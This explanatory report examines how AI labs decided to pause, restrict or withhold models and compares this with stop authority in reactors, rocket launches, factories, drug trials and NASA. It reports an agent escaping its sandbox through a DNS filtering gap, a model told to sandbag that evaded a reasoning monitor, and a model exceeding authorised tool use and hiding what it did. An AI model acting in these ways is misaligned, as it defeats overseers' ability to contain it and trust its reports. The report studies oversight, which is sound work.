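A real alarm fired within five weeks of the new arrangements taking effect. On Sunday 20 September, an agent in training was working on a research question in a sandbox without general internet access. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names with addresses, and used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot.

*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the timing from OpenAI's incident report. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

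Detection worked well this time, and the delay came afterwards. An agent on the internet looks like a clear violation of a critical boundary, so under the 30-minute rule staff should have paused the run about two hours earlier.

Neither Stan nor TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* explains what staff did in the meantime. They may have been investigating, trying to make the automatic stop work, or assuming that it had worked, which is a danger with any automatic stop that doesn't confirm the result. The agent seems to have done little harm in the extra time, but an agent attacking another company could have done a great deal.

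Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough. The company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added two independent layers of blocking.

### Turning a decision into a stop

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system of the same name that tracks the company's research jobs and can stop them. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The stop happens in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher hasn't built a stop function into an experiment. Each job needs permission to keep producing output, and the delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the system briefly stores the last permission it gave. OpenAI is trying to reduce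 the delay to zero.

If Control Room fails, frontier models in research stop producing output, so an agent couldn't keep itself running just by disabling Control Room. Staff overlooked a version of a model during the July shutdown, and a central record of every job should make that kind of mistake less likely.

But the 35 seconds start only when someone decides to stop. In September, the decision and the manual shutdown together took about two and a half hours. A faster switch helps most if the person who notices the problem is allowed to use it without asking anyone.

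That person also needs to know what kind of stop to order. *Control Channel*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists the commands for controlling a test in Inspect, the institute's evaluation software. "Cancel" ends a task. "Drain" prevents new attempts from starting but lets those under way finish. "Pause" also prevents new work from starting, but it freezes attempts under way only if the operator adds an extra instruction. A responder who paused a hacking test without that instruction might leave an agent running in the middle of a break-in.

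A released model is harder to stop than a research job. According to a Bloomberg report that Stan cites, a large model runs at many sites in different countries, designed so that one breakdown doesn't take the service offline, and some of those sites may be outside the developer's control.

### One person in charge

Software companies have long had to make urgent decisions with incomplete information, such as when a faulty update takes a payment system offline. Many of them appoint an incident commander, who runs the response from the moment someone declares an incident until it is over. The idea comes from firefighting agencies in California, which developed a common command system in the 1970s after separate fire services had coordinated badly during large fires.

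The commander decides what happens next and usually leaves repairs to specialists, who investigate and make changes. Another person keeps managers and customers informed. The commander remains responsible for any task they haven't delegated, so nobody can assume that someone else is doing it. Commanders take turns on a rota, and when one goes off shift, the next explicitly accepts the role. During the incident, the commander can give instructions to people who are normally more senior.

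Suppose the three OpenAI teams receive a page at 02:30. The commander on duty asks the security engineer whether any traffic has left the company and the researcher how much work a pause would lose. At 02:40 the engineer can't rule out a leak, and the researcher wants another hour to examine the logs. The commander orders a pause, asks a named engineer to carry it out and waits for confirmation that output has stopped. The researcher can examine the logs while the model is paused.

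In its August plan, OpenAI promises clearer decision rights but doesn't mention putting one commander in charge. A commander with the authority to stop a run would remove the risk that three teams wait for one another. Companies readily let a commander withdraw a faulty update, because they can reinstall it the next day. They may be more reluctant to let one pause a large training run, because an idle day wastes a lot of computing power. If the commander had to phone an executive first, much of the delay would return. A company could instead let the commander pause any run immediately and require an executive's approval to restart it.

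### Why most pauses should prove needless

A monitor that makes very few mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms if real danger is rare. Suppose a lab carries out 1,000,000 runs in a year, and 100 of them will cause serious harm unless someone intervenes. If the monitor catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, staff will receive 90 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so about 8% of the alerts will be real.

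Whether to pause on an 8% chance depends on what a pause costs and what it prevents. Let *C* be the cost of a pause, *H* the harm it averts and *p* the probability that the alert is real. Pausing costs *C* in every case. Continuing costs nothing if the alert is false and *H* if it is real, so the expected cost of continuing is *p* × *H*. Pausing is cheaper when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*H*.

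If a pause costs $1 million and the harm would be $500 million, pausing is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 1 in 500, or 0.2%. The 8% chance after an alert is about forty times higher. Pausing on all 1,090 alerts would cost about $1.1 billion and avert $45 billion of harm, although eleven out of twelve pauses would be unnecessary. Pausing on every alert would remain worthwhile until the monitor wrongly flagged about 4.5% of harmless runs, 45 times as many as in the example.

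Nobody can estimate the harm, *H*, precisely, but the decision often doesn't require a precise figure. If an alert has an 8% chance of being real and a pause costs $1 million, pausing is worthwhile when the harm would exceed $12.5 million. A large enough guess at *H* would justify any pause, but continuing can also be the better choice under this rule. If *H* is $500 million and stopping a very large run would cost $50 million, the threshold rises to 10%, and an 8% chance would not justify a pause on its own.

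The calculation assumes that a pause prevents all of the harm. But a pause can fail because it comes too late or because staff restart the run without finding the cause, as OpenAI did in July. If half of all pauses fail, the expected benefit halves and the threshold doubles to 0.4%.

The same reasoning applies to the 30-minute allowance. Waiting avoids the cost of a pause when staff clear a false alert within that time. If they clear nine out of ten false alerts, waiting saves an average of about $0.8 million per alert. But the expected harm from each alert is about $41 million, so waiting costs more than it saves if over 2% of that harm would occur in the first half hour. On these figures, a lab should usually pause first and investigate afterwards. When it works, OpenAI's automatic stop for internet access follows that order.

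None of this helps with the ten harmful runs that the monitor misses. OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning where it is available, but Fortune points out that this reasoning doesn't always reflect the model's motives accurately. The monitors also inspect the model's internal activity and tool use, which gives them other ways to catch a run whose reasoning looks innocent. Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers, by OpenAI's estimate, whether or not anyone acts on the alerts.

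### What false alarms do to the people who answer them

People who answer many false alarms start to respond more slowly or stop believing the alarm, a problem known as alarm fatigue. In the example, an engineer who handles 20 alerts has about an 18% chance of finding that all of them were false. That engineer will have woken colleagues at night, interrupted their experiments and apologised 20 times. The next alert will probably be false too, and dismissing it will seem reasonable.

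The 30-minute rule lets staff avoid a pause by declaring an alert false, which makes it vulnerable to mistakes by tired responders. If they wrongly dismissed 30% of the real alerts, another 27 harmful runs would continue, at a cost of $13.5 billion. That is more than ten times what the lab would spend by pausing on every alert.

One remedy is to filter alerts before they reach a person. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that precede the human response, from probes of a model's internal activity to an automated investigation. A company of OpenAI's size could hardly manage without them. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that an earlier system reviewed tens of millions of interactions with the company's coding agents. If that system wrongly flagged 0.1% of even ten million interactions,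 it would produce 10,000 false alerts.

Each layer of filtering can also discard real warnings. Suppose a second check removes 95% of the false alerts in the example but also 10% of the real ones. Staff would receive about 131 alerts instead of 1,090, and 62% would be real. The lab would save about $950 million by avoiding needless pauses, but it would miss nine more harmful runs, which would cost $4.5 billion. The filter is therefore worth using only if, without it, fatigue would lead staff to dismiss at least eight of the 90 real alerts.

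Making pauses less disruptive would also help. If staff can freeze a run and resume it an hour later without losing work, a false alarm annoys fewer people, and the lab can reasonably act on weaker evidence.

Managers influence responders' decisions through what they criticise. People can see the disruption a needless pause causes and who ordered it, but a pause that prevents a disaster may also look needless, because nothing happens afterwards. If managers judge responders by the share of their pauses that proved necessary, a responder in the example who follows the rule perfectly will be right 8% of the time. Managers could instead ask whether the pause was justified by what the responder knew at the time. They should also check a sample of the alerts that staff dismissed, since those include the serious mistakes.

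## When has a warning stopped a model?

Since May 2025, warnings have led Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict, pause or withhold several models. Most of these stops were partial and lasted weeks, and work then resumed under tighter controls. In its announcements, OpenAI attributes its decisions to "we" and doesn't name the person or body that made them.

### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections. Its policy required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled out that capability in earlier models but could not do so for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model was that capable. In one of its trials, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological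 weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet.

The decision belonged to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer under the policy in force at the time. It caused no visible delay, because Anthropic had prepared. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), a web page that logs changes to the policy, includes an outline of the planned safeguards from October 2024, seven months before the release. They included filters to check users' requests and the model's answers in real time, slower monitoring for misuse, and quick repairs whenever someone found a way round the filters. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, didn't need ASL-3, so the company could still use its tests to tell one new model from another.

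On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic also made ASL-3 easier to meet. The standard requires security against people who might steal the model. It had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state, but Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It called this a minor revision. The change may have been realistic, since few companies could stop a determined insider with a government's help, but Anthropic met the standard partly by changing it.

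### A limited release for Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from most customers because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic first gave it to selected organisations that could use it to repair their own software. In June, the company released a safer version, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the June release.

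Anthropic's policy doesn't seem to have required this restriction. In February, the company had given up its general commitment to halt, and its two remaining commitments to delay apply to models that can automate AI research. The restriction determined which outsiders could have access to the model and for how long, but it didn't stop Anthropic from using or developing it.

### Astra's four weeks

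OpenAI evaluated its upcoming Astra model in early August 2026, while it was still dealing with the Hugging Face breach. After a few days of tests and expert assessments, it concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks if it meets either of two conditions:

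- Without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

After the finding, OpenAI paused the internal activities on Astra that did not meet new, stricter security controls and let the others continue. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay the release.

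On 18 August a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still waiting to meet the new requirements. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work into the secure environments first. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra, until it had more evidence that its models would behave as intended. That run restarted on 28 August.

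On 1 September OpenAI announced the firmer finding that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, staff built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate assessments led by experts, it built an attack that could run commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

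In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also simulated the conditions of the Hugging Face breach, using the hardest tasks from ExploitGym. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

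This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from tests that OpenAI designed and ran. On 9 September, six days after the release, the company amended *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its main safety document for the model. It added that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

The release began on 3 September, four weeks after the finding. OpenAI first gave the model to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared this with Anthropic's handling of Mythos, because early users would again have time to fix weaknesses. A smaller group of testers got the most advanced cyber functions.

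### Who cleared Astra?

OpenAI's board safety committee presumably cleared Astra, because its job includes reviewing major releases. When the committee became independent in 2024, OpenAI wrote that company leaders would brief it on the safety tests for such releases, and that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release. But neither the 1 September announcement nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, mentions a committee review.

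That silence is weak evidence of whether the committee questioned Astra's safeguards closely or accepted the company's assessment after a short briefing. In November 2025, Fortune reported that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, had declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. He disclosed only six months later, when he testified in court, that the committee had requested two delays.

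It is also unclear who made the original finding. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, explained the Critical designation to reporters. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had spoken at the August briefing. Neither appearance shows who made the decision. Under OpenAI's rules, the chief executive or a designate would have had the final say.

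### Did the Critical rule cause the training pause?

OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune called this the first time the company had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns, and noted that the Preparedness Framework committed OpenAI to pausing once a model became Critical. Readers could easily conclude that the framework caused the pause.

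The timing suggests that the Astra finding did not prompt the pause in training. On 18 August, OpenAI gave both the breach and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. On 1 September, it wrote that after the breach it had paused the training for two weeks to make its training systems more secure. Neither post gives the dates of the pause, but if it began around 20 July, when OpenAI connected its models with the breach, it ended before the Astra finding. Axios reported that an OpenAI employee at a security conference earlier in the week of that finding had already described the company as "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

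The finding of 6 August led to further pauses, but these may not have been the halt that the framework requires at the Critical threshold. OpenAI didn't declare that Astra had reached the threshold until 1 September, four days after the large training run resumed and two days before the release.

OpenAI can fairly argue that it acted early, because it tightened security when it only suspected that Astra was Critical and had the safeguards in place by the time it was sure. But OpenAI also chose when to treat that suspicion as confirmed. Without a published Critical standard, outsiders had nothing to check the company's claim against when it said Astra's safeguards were sufficient. In 2025, Anthropic had at least described its planned protections before it needed them.

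### When nothing can be ruled out

The "cannot rule out" standard reverses the burden of proof, so a company doesn't wait for proof of danger before adding safeguards.

One of Astra's biology tests, for example, has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge someone would need to create a biological threat. The warning level is the experts' score of 80%, or 48 correct answers. Astra answered 38 correctly and refused or avoided another 16. OpenAI counted those 16 as correct too, which raised the score to 54, or 90%. Nobody knows how many of the 16 Astra could have answered correctly, but ten would have brought it to the warning level.

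Astra exceeded the warning level in three of four such tests, and OpenAI treated it as High in biology as a precaution. The company thinks two of the tests may be saturated, meaning models now score too well to be distinguished by their results.

The standard's main weakness is saturation. Once every new model exceeds a test's warning level, the company can't use that test to rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, whether the model is slightly better than the last one or far more dangerous. This is a minor problem if crossing the threshold only means keeping existing safeguards, but if it means halting development, the company must stop work on every new model or rely on its own judgement.

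Anthropic reached this point with automated AI research in February 2026, when it admitted that its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 was more subjective than it would like. If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own and how it had reduced them. Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for all models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6. This is a sensible response to doubt when the required safeguard is a report, but a company can't so easily halt training as a precaution for every model it builds.

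Companies can also write harder tests. To judge whether Astra was Critical in biology, OpenAI retired two of its three existing tests and added three new ones. Astra stayed below the Critical level on all four, so OpenAI concluded that it didn't need Critical safeguards. The new tests may well be better, but the staff who choose the tests and set the warning levels now strongly influence whether a threshold can be ruled out, and the frameworks contain much less about them than about the executives who sign.

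Even a hard test measures what a model can do only if the model is trying. Deliberately doing badly is called sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught it on fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. The same monitor caught GPT-5.6 Sol on nearly all such questions. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect Astra sandbagging if the model tried to hide it.

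Astra did this only because researchers told it to, and a model that never sandbags unprompted would still show its capabilities when tested. But a low score is now weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability. To rule out a dangerous one, a company also needs a reason to believe the model isn't hiding it, and that is harder to measure than test performance.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the September halt

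On 28 September 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. According to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026), the company had planned to launch the model in October and could have announced it at a developer conference on 29 September.

Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. Gangwar adds that the model used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its task, without asking permission, and tried to hide what it had or hadn't done. OpenAI concluded that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After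 It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

This standard of proof is much easier to meet than the one for Critical capability. OpenAI compared GPT-6.1 Astra with a model already on sale and found the new model less trustworthy. It didn't have to show that Astra could kill thousands of people, or even that OpenAI couldn't rule this out. Such a comparison also avoids the problem of saturation, as long as the older model's score leaves room for the new one to score higher or lower. But it allows standards to slip if the older model was already unsafe.

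No capability threshold required OpenAI to withhold the model, because its Preparedness Framework has none for deceiving users or exceeding instructions. In August OpenAI had announced that it would require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, as part of an approach that extends beyond the framework, but it published no pass mark. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) says the company had "chosen" not to release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly explained the reasons, but that doesn't establish that she had the authority to decide.

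OpenAI may still have used GPT-6.1 Astra internally. The company had introduced an alignment test that Astra models must pass before any internal use. A model that passes then goes through a period of restricted use before staff can widely use it as a coding agent. GPT-6.1 Astra may have passed the internal test and then failed a stricter one for release, or it may never have reached the release test. In November OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

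OpenAI separately halted training in late September after an agent got onto the internet. This warning was about containment rather than what the model could do or whether it told the truth. Nobody had to estimate a capability, because the agent had already crossed a boundary. The halt lasted at most eleven days.

### Did the frameworks bind?

A framework is fully binding if it makes leaders stop when they would rather continue. The table shows how far published rules called for each decision.

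| Case | Did a published rule call for it? | Who decided? | How long did it last? | What happened next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | Yes | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the policy | No visible delay | Release with ASL-3 |
| Limited release of Claude Mythos Preview | Apparently not | Anthropic; no person identified | About two months | Release of a safer version |
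| OpenAI's training pause after the breach | Probably not | OpenAI; no person identified | Two weeks | Smaller-scale training under stricter controls |
| Restrictions on Astra | Partly; the rule to halt applied only once OpenAI judged the model Critical | OpenAI; no person identified | Four weeks from finding to release | Phased release; large training run resumed |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | No capability threshold applied | OpenAI; no person identified | No release date given | Later model released in November |
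| OpenAI's September training halt | No known rule for a halt across several models | OpenAI; no person identified | Up to eleven days | Training could resume on 1 October, with added blocking |

The Opus 4 decision is the best evidence that a framework can constrain a lab. Anthropic had promised stronger safeguards before it had a model that needed them, and it applied them on evidence that fell short of proof. Without the policy, it might have waited for that proof. But the rule allowed Anthropic to release the model as soon as the safeguards were in place, so the decision doesn't show whether the company would give up a launch.

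Astra's case is more mixed. The framework probably made some response more likely. The Critical threshold gave staff a definition to test against, and OpenAI announced its finding within a day, after which it would have been awkward to carry on as before. But OpenAI decided which activities to pause, which safeguards were sufficient and when to restart. At the time, it also had other strong reasons to improve its security because of the breach.

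The remaining decisions show that leaders will sometimes restrict a model when no threshold requires it. That willingness is reassuring, but it makes the frameworks' influence harder to measure. If OpenAI would withhold GPT-6.1 Astra without a rule, it might also have delayed the model without one.

Leaders can also decide that no pause is necessary. After OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios wrote that both companies were slowing or staging some releases but that "neither is stopping". Anthropic may have been right about its guardrails, but in August it was free to judge that for itself.

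The commercial cost of stopping a model probably affects these choices too. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra and the week after releasing two smaller GPT-6 models, so its customers still had new products. OpenAI's most complete stop, the shutdown of the research model behind the Hugging Face breach, came only after real harm had occurred.

On this evidence, the frameworks influenced what the companies tested and which protections they added, but leaders still decided when a rule applied and when they had satisfied it. A clearer test would be a case in which safety staff advised a halt, the chief executive wanted to continue, and the company halted because of the rule. No such case is publicly known, though one could have happened in private, perhaps behind one of the two delays that Kolter's committee requested.

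Paul Christiano, who joined that committee in September, wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026). Outsiders can verify when OpenAI released Astra and test some of its safeguards. To judge whether the framework bound anyone, they would also need a dated record of who recommended each pause, who approved each restart and whether anyone objected.

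## Who can stop work in reactors, rocket launches, factories and drug trials?

In several older industries, some people can stop dangerous or faulty work without asking an executive. A reactor operator can shut down a power station, and a range safety officer can destroy an uncrewed rocket in flight. But the committee that monitors a drug trial only advises the company running it, and NASA's head can overrule the agency's technical authorities when they refuse an approval.

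| Setting | Who may stop? | On what evidence? | Who may restart? | What protects the person who stops? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor | Automatic system or a licensed operator | Preset limits, or abnormal conditions | Plant management after an independent check; the regulator, if the reactor exceeded a safety limit | A written duty to act and a "no blame" policy |
| Rocket launch | Range safety officer or automatic system | Criteria written before the flight | Nobody, once the rocket is destroyed; a held countdown resumes when conditions are met | A separate chain of command |
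| Toyota assembly line | Any worker on the line | Anything that looks wrong | Team leader and worker | Managers who treat a stop as useful |
| Drug trial | The sponsor, advised by a monitoring committee | Interim results, often against limits set in advance | The sponsor, sometimes only with a regulator's consent | Committee members don't work for the sponsor |
| NASA programme | Technical authority, by refusing approval | A departure from a technical or safety requirement | The programme, once the authority agrees or a more senior official overrules it | Separate funding and reporting line |

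### Nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Operating Reactor Scram Trending* defines a scram as the sudden shutdown of a reactor, usually by rapid insertion of control rods. *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, a US federal regulation, requires safety limits on the variables that matter most to the physical barriers around radioactive material. A reactor that exceeds a safety limit must shut down, and it can't run again until the Commission authorises it.

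The plant must also set its automatic protection to act before the reactor reaches the limit. If a pressure limit were 100 units, for instance, engineers might set the automatic shutdown at 90 to allow for measurement error and the time the control rods take to drop.

One plant's specification, the NRC's *Safety Limits and Limiting Safety System Settings*, provides four instrument channels to monitor the reactor. In the design described in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*, a scram (emergency shutdown) needs a signal in each of two trip channels. One faulty sensor therefore can't shut down the reactor, and the system still works if one component fails.

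Operators can also shut down a reactor. Under *SSG 76*, a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, they have a duty to trip the reactor if the automatic system fails or the procedures call for it. The NRC's training manual, *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, sets a broader expectation that every licensed operator will take conservative action, including a manual scram (shutdown), when they meet abnormal reactor conditions. Outside normal hours, the shift supervisor takes on the plant manager's responsibilities, so no one has to call an executive. Another section of the rules in eCFR allows a plant to depart from its licence conditions in an emergency if it has no other adequate way to protect the public.

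The IAEA guide tells operators to treat every alarm as valid unless other readings prove it wrong. OpenAI's 30-minute rule likewise puts the burden of proof on showing that an alarm is false. But reactors have nuisance alarms, which sound repeatedly for no good reason, and the NRC manual lets the crew disable one that they can't quickly fix. It warns operators to be especially careful while a nuisance alarm persists, because people tend to assume it is the source of any new sound.

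Operators use this authority regularly. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, an industry website's tally of NRC reports, lists 779 US scrams between January 2011 and November 2026. Operators initiated 315 of them, about 40%. Scrams averaged 41 a year over the last five full years. The NRC oversees 95 reactors, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, so a typical reactor scrams about once every 2.3 years.

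A scram is expensive. Reactors have recently taken about 11 days on average to return to 95% power. At an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor that lost 11 full days of output would forgo about $10.6 million. A scram also hurts the plant's safety record, and the NRC's main indicator counts manual and automatic scrams alike, as the industry group NEI (2026) notes. Operators therefore gain nothing by waiting for the automatic system to act, but a scram that proves unnecessary still reduces the plant's revenue and worsens its safety record.

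These figures show that operators are willing to stop a reactor, but not how often they should have stopped one and didn't. The system also suits sudden changes better than slow decline, such as the corrosion that workers found at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002. *Cumulative Effects of Regulation*, by the watchdog group EFMR, reproduces a 1997 report in which congressional auditors studied three plants with long histories of uncorrected safety problems. Inspectors told the auditors that the guidance on when to shut down a plant didn't cover every situation.

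### Rocket launches

A range safety officer protects people and property near a rocket's path, but generally not the rocket or its cargo. NASA's *Range Flight Safety Requirements* (2018) gives the officer the authority to hold a countdown, abort an operation or terminate a flight. The mission team wants the rocket to reach orbit, but the officer has to consider only where it might come down.

The standard requires written criteria for destroying an uncrewed rocket. They must cover at least three situations:

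- Valid data show the rocket crossing a boundary set before the flight, and no other documented protection applies.
- Nobody knows where the rocket is or how it is performing, it could still cross a boundary, and ending the flight would reduce the risk.
- The rocket is far off course or flying so erratically that nobody can control it.

The missing-data criterion works like a "cannot rule out" standard. If tracking fails 70 seconds after launch while the rocket could still reach a town, the officer doesn't need evidence that it has turned towards the town to act.

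The officer must have at least two independent sources of tracking data. At least one must be independent of the rocket's guidance system, because data from a faulty guidance system might show the rocket on course when it isn't. Engineers must show with 95% confidence that the system that sends the destruct command is 99.9% reliable.

A launch programme can't relax the safety rules for itself. NASA accepts a flight without review by more senior managers only if the expected number of public casualties is no more than one per 10,000 flights. At US Space Force ranges, the local commander approves any tailored version of the rules and by default has the power to waive them, according to Space Systems Command's *SSCMAN 91-710*.

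Officers rarely have to destroy a rocket, but the system has worked when they needed it. Defense Daily's *U.S. Space Force Looks to Range of the Future 2028 Initiative* recounts how an Antares rocket carrying supplies to the International Space Station failed moments after lift-off in Virginia on 28 October 2014, and an officer triggered the termination system before the rocket hit the ground. But a stop command can be too weak. When SpaceX's first full Starship test went wrong in April 2023, the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up after its termination system fired.

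Software is replacing the officer's judgement during flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo* describes onboard systems that automatically end a stray rocket's flight, which lets the Space Force support more launches with fewer staff. All new US rockets have had to carry such a system since 2025, according to the magazine's *How the Space Force Is Supporting NASA’s Artemis II Mission*. The Artemis II rocket, an older design, didn't have one, so the range needed around 28 people at its consoles instead of the usual four or five.

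Automation moves the decision to the people who write the criteria before launch, when nobody is watching a billion-dollar payload climb.

### Toyota's andon cord

A worker on a Toyota assembly line who notices a loose bolt or a missing part can pull a cord above the line, or press a button in newer plants. This sets off a light and a tune that call the team leader. The line usually keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that work station, which gives the two of them up to about a minute to fix the problem. The leader cancels the call if they fix it in time; otherwise, that section of the line stops until the problem is fixed.

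The worker doesn't need proof or any particular kind of evidence. The worker's protection depends mainly on how managers react. Another pull is more likely if a leader arrives quickly and helps, and less likely if the leader complains about lost output.

According to a widely repeated press comparison from the 2000s, workers pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, and twice a week at a Ford plant in Michigan that had installed the same kind of cord. Ford's workers had the formal authority to stop the line but hardly used it. The figures aren't scientific, but a difference that large is hard to explain by the quality of the parts.

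A joint venture between Toyota and General Motors in Fremont, California, is better evidence that the system can work outside Japan. From 1984 it employed many of the workers from a GM factory that had closed with a reputation for poor quality, and within a few years its cars were nearly as free of defects as those Toyota built in Japan. The plant also changed training, job security and management, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the cord.

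The cord also helps only with problems a worker can see. In 2009 and 2010 Toyota recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator or the pedal could stick. These were mostly design faults, so a worker fitting a pedal built to specification had no reason to pull the cord.

### Drug trials

A data monitoring committee is a small group of doctors and statisticians who review a clinical trial's results while it is still running. The sponsor, usually a drug company, doesn't know which patients are doing better, because seeing the results could bias how it runs the trial. The committee can recommend that the trial continue, change or stop, but US guidance from 2006 leaves the decision to the sponsor.

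Like a drug trial's monitoring committee, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and someone else decides. But the trial committee's members come from outside the drug company and see interim results that its executives haven't seen, so an executive who rejects their advice can't claim to have read those results more carefully.

The committee and the sponsor normally agree in advance how strong the evidence must be to stop a trial, because repeated checks raise the chance of a false positive. Suppose a drug has no effect, and a committee checks the results five times with the usual test of statistical significance, which gives a false positive 5% of the time. If the committee stops the trial whenever the results pass, the chance of a false positive over the whole trial rises to about 14%. Statisticians therefore demand much stronger evidence at early checks. Many committees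 accept weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than to stop it because the drug works.

The arrangement can make a company give up a valuable product. In December 2006, the committee for a trial of torcetrapib, Pfizer's experimental cholesterol drug, found 82 deaths among patients taking it and 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer stopped the trial and abandoned the drug almost at once, after spending roughly $800 million on it. The decision was still Pfizer's to make, but continuing would have been hard to defend.

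A committee can also take its concerns about a sponsor directly to health officials. In March 2021 the committee monitoring AstraZeneca's US vaccine trial told American health officials that the company might have published outdated results, and the officials made the concern public within hours. AstraZeneca soon issued revised figures.

Not every trial has a committee, since US regulations require one only for certain emergency research. There is no complete count of how often committees recommend stopping. Stopping a trial early because the treatment seems to work also tends to exaggerate the benefit. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials stopped this way with 424 similar trials that were not. At the average exaggeration it found, a treatment that cut deaths by 20% would have appeared to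 cut them by about 43%.

### NASA's technical authority

After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, investigators recommended that NASA give control of its technical requirements to engineers who didn't answer to the shuttle programme. NASA now has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety, and health. A manager still runs each programme and is responsible for it, but needs the relevant authority's agreement to depart from a requirement or accept certain safety risks.

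Their power is narrower than a range safety officer's. They don't stop a mission directly, but a programme that can't meet a requirement needs their agreement to an alternative before it can properly go ahead. Their funding and career reviews come through a separate management chain, so the manager whose schedule they delay can't punish them.

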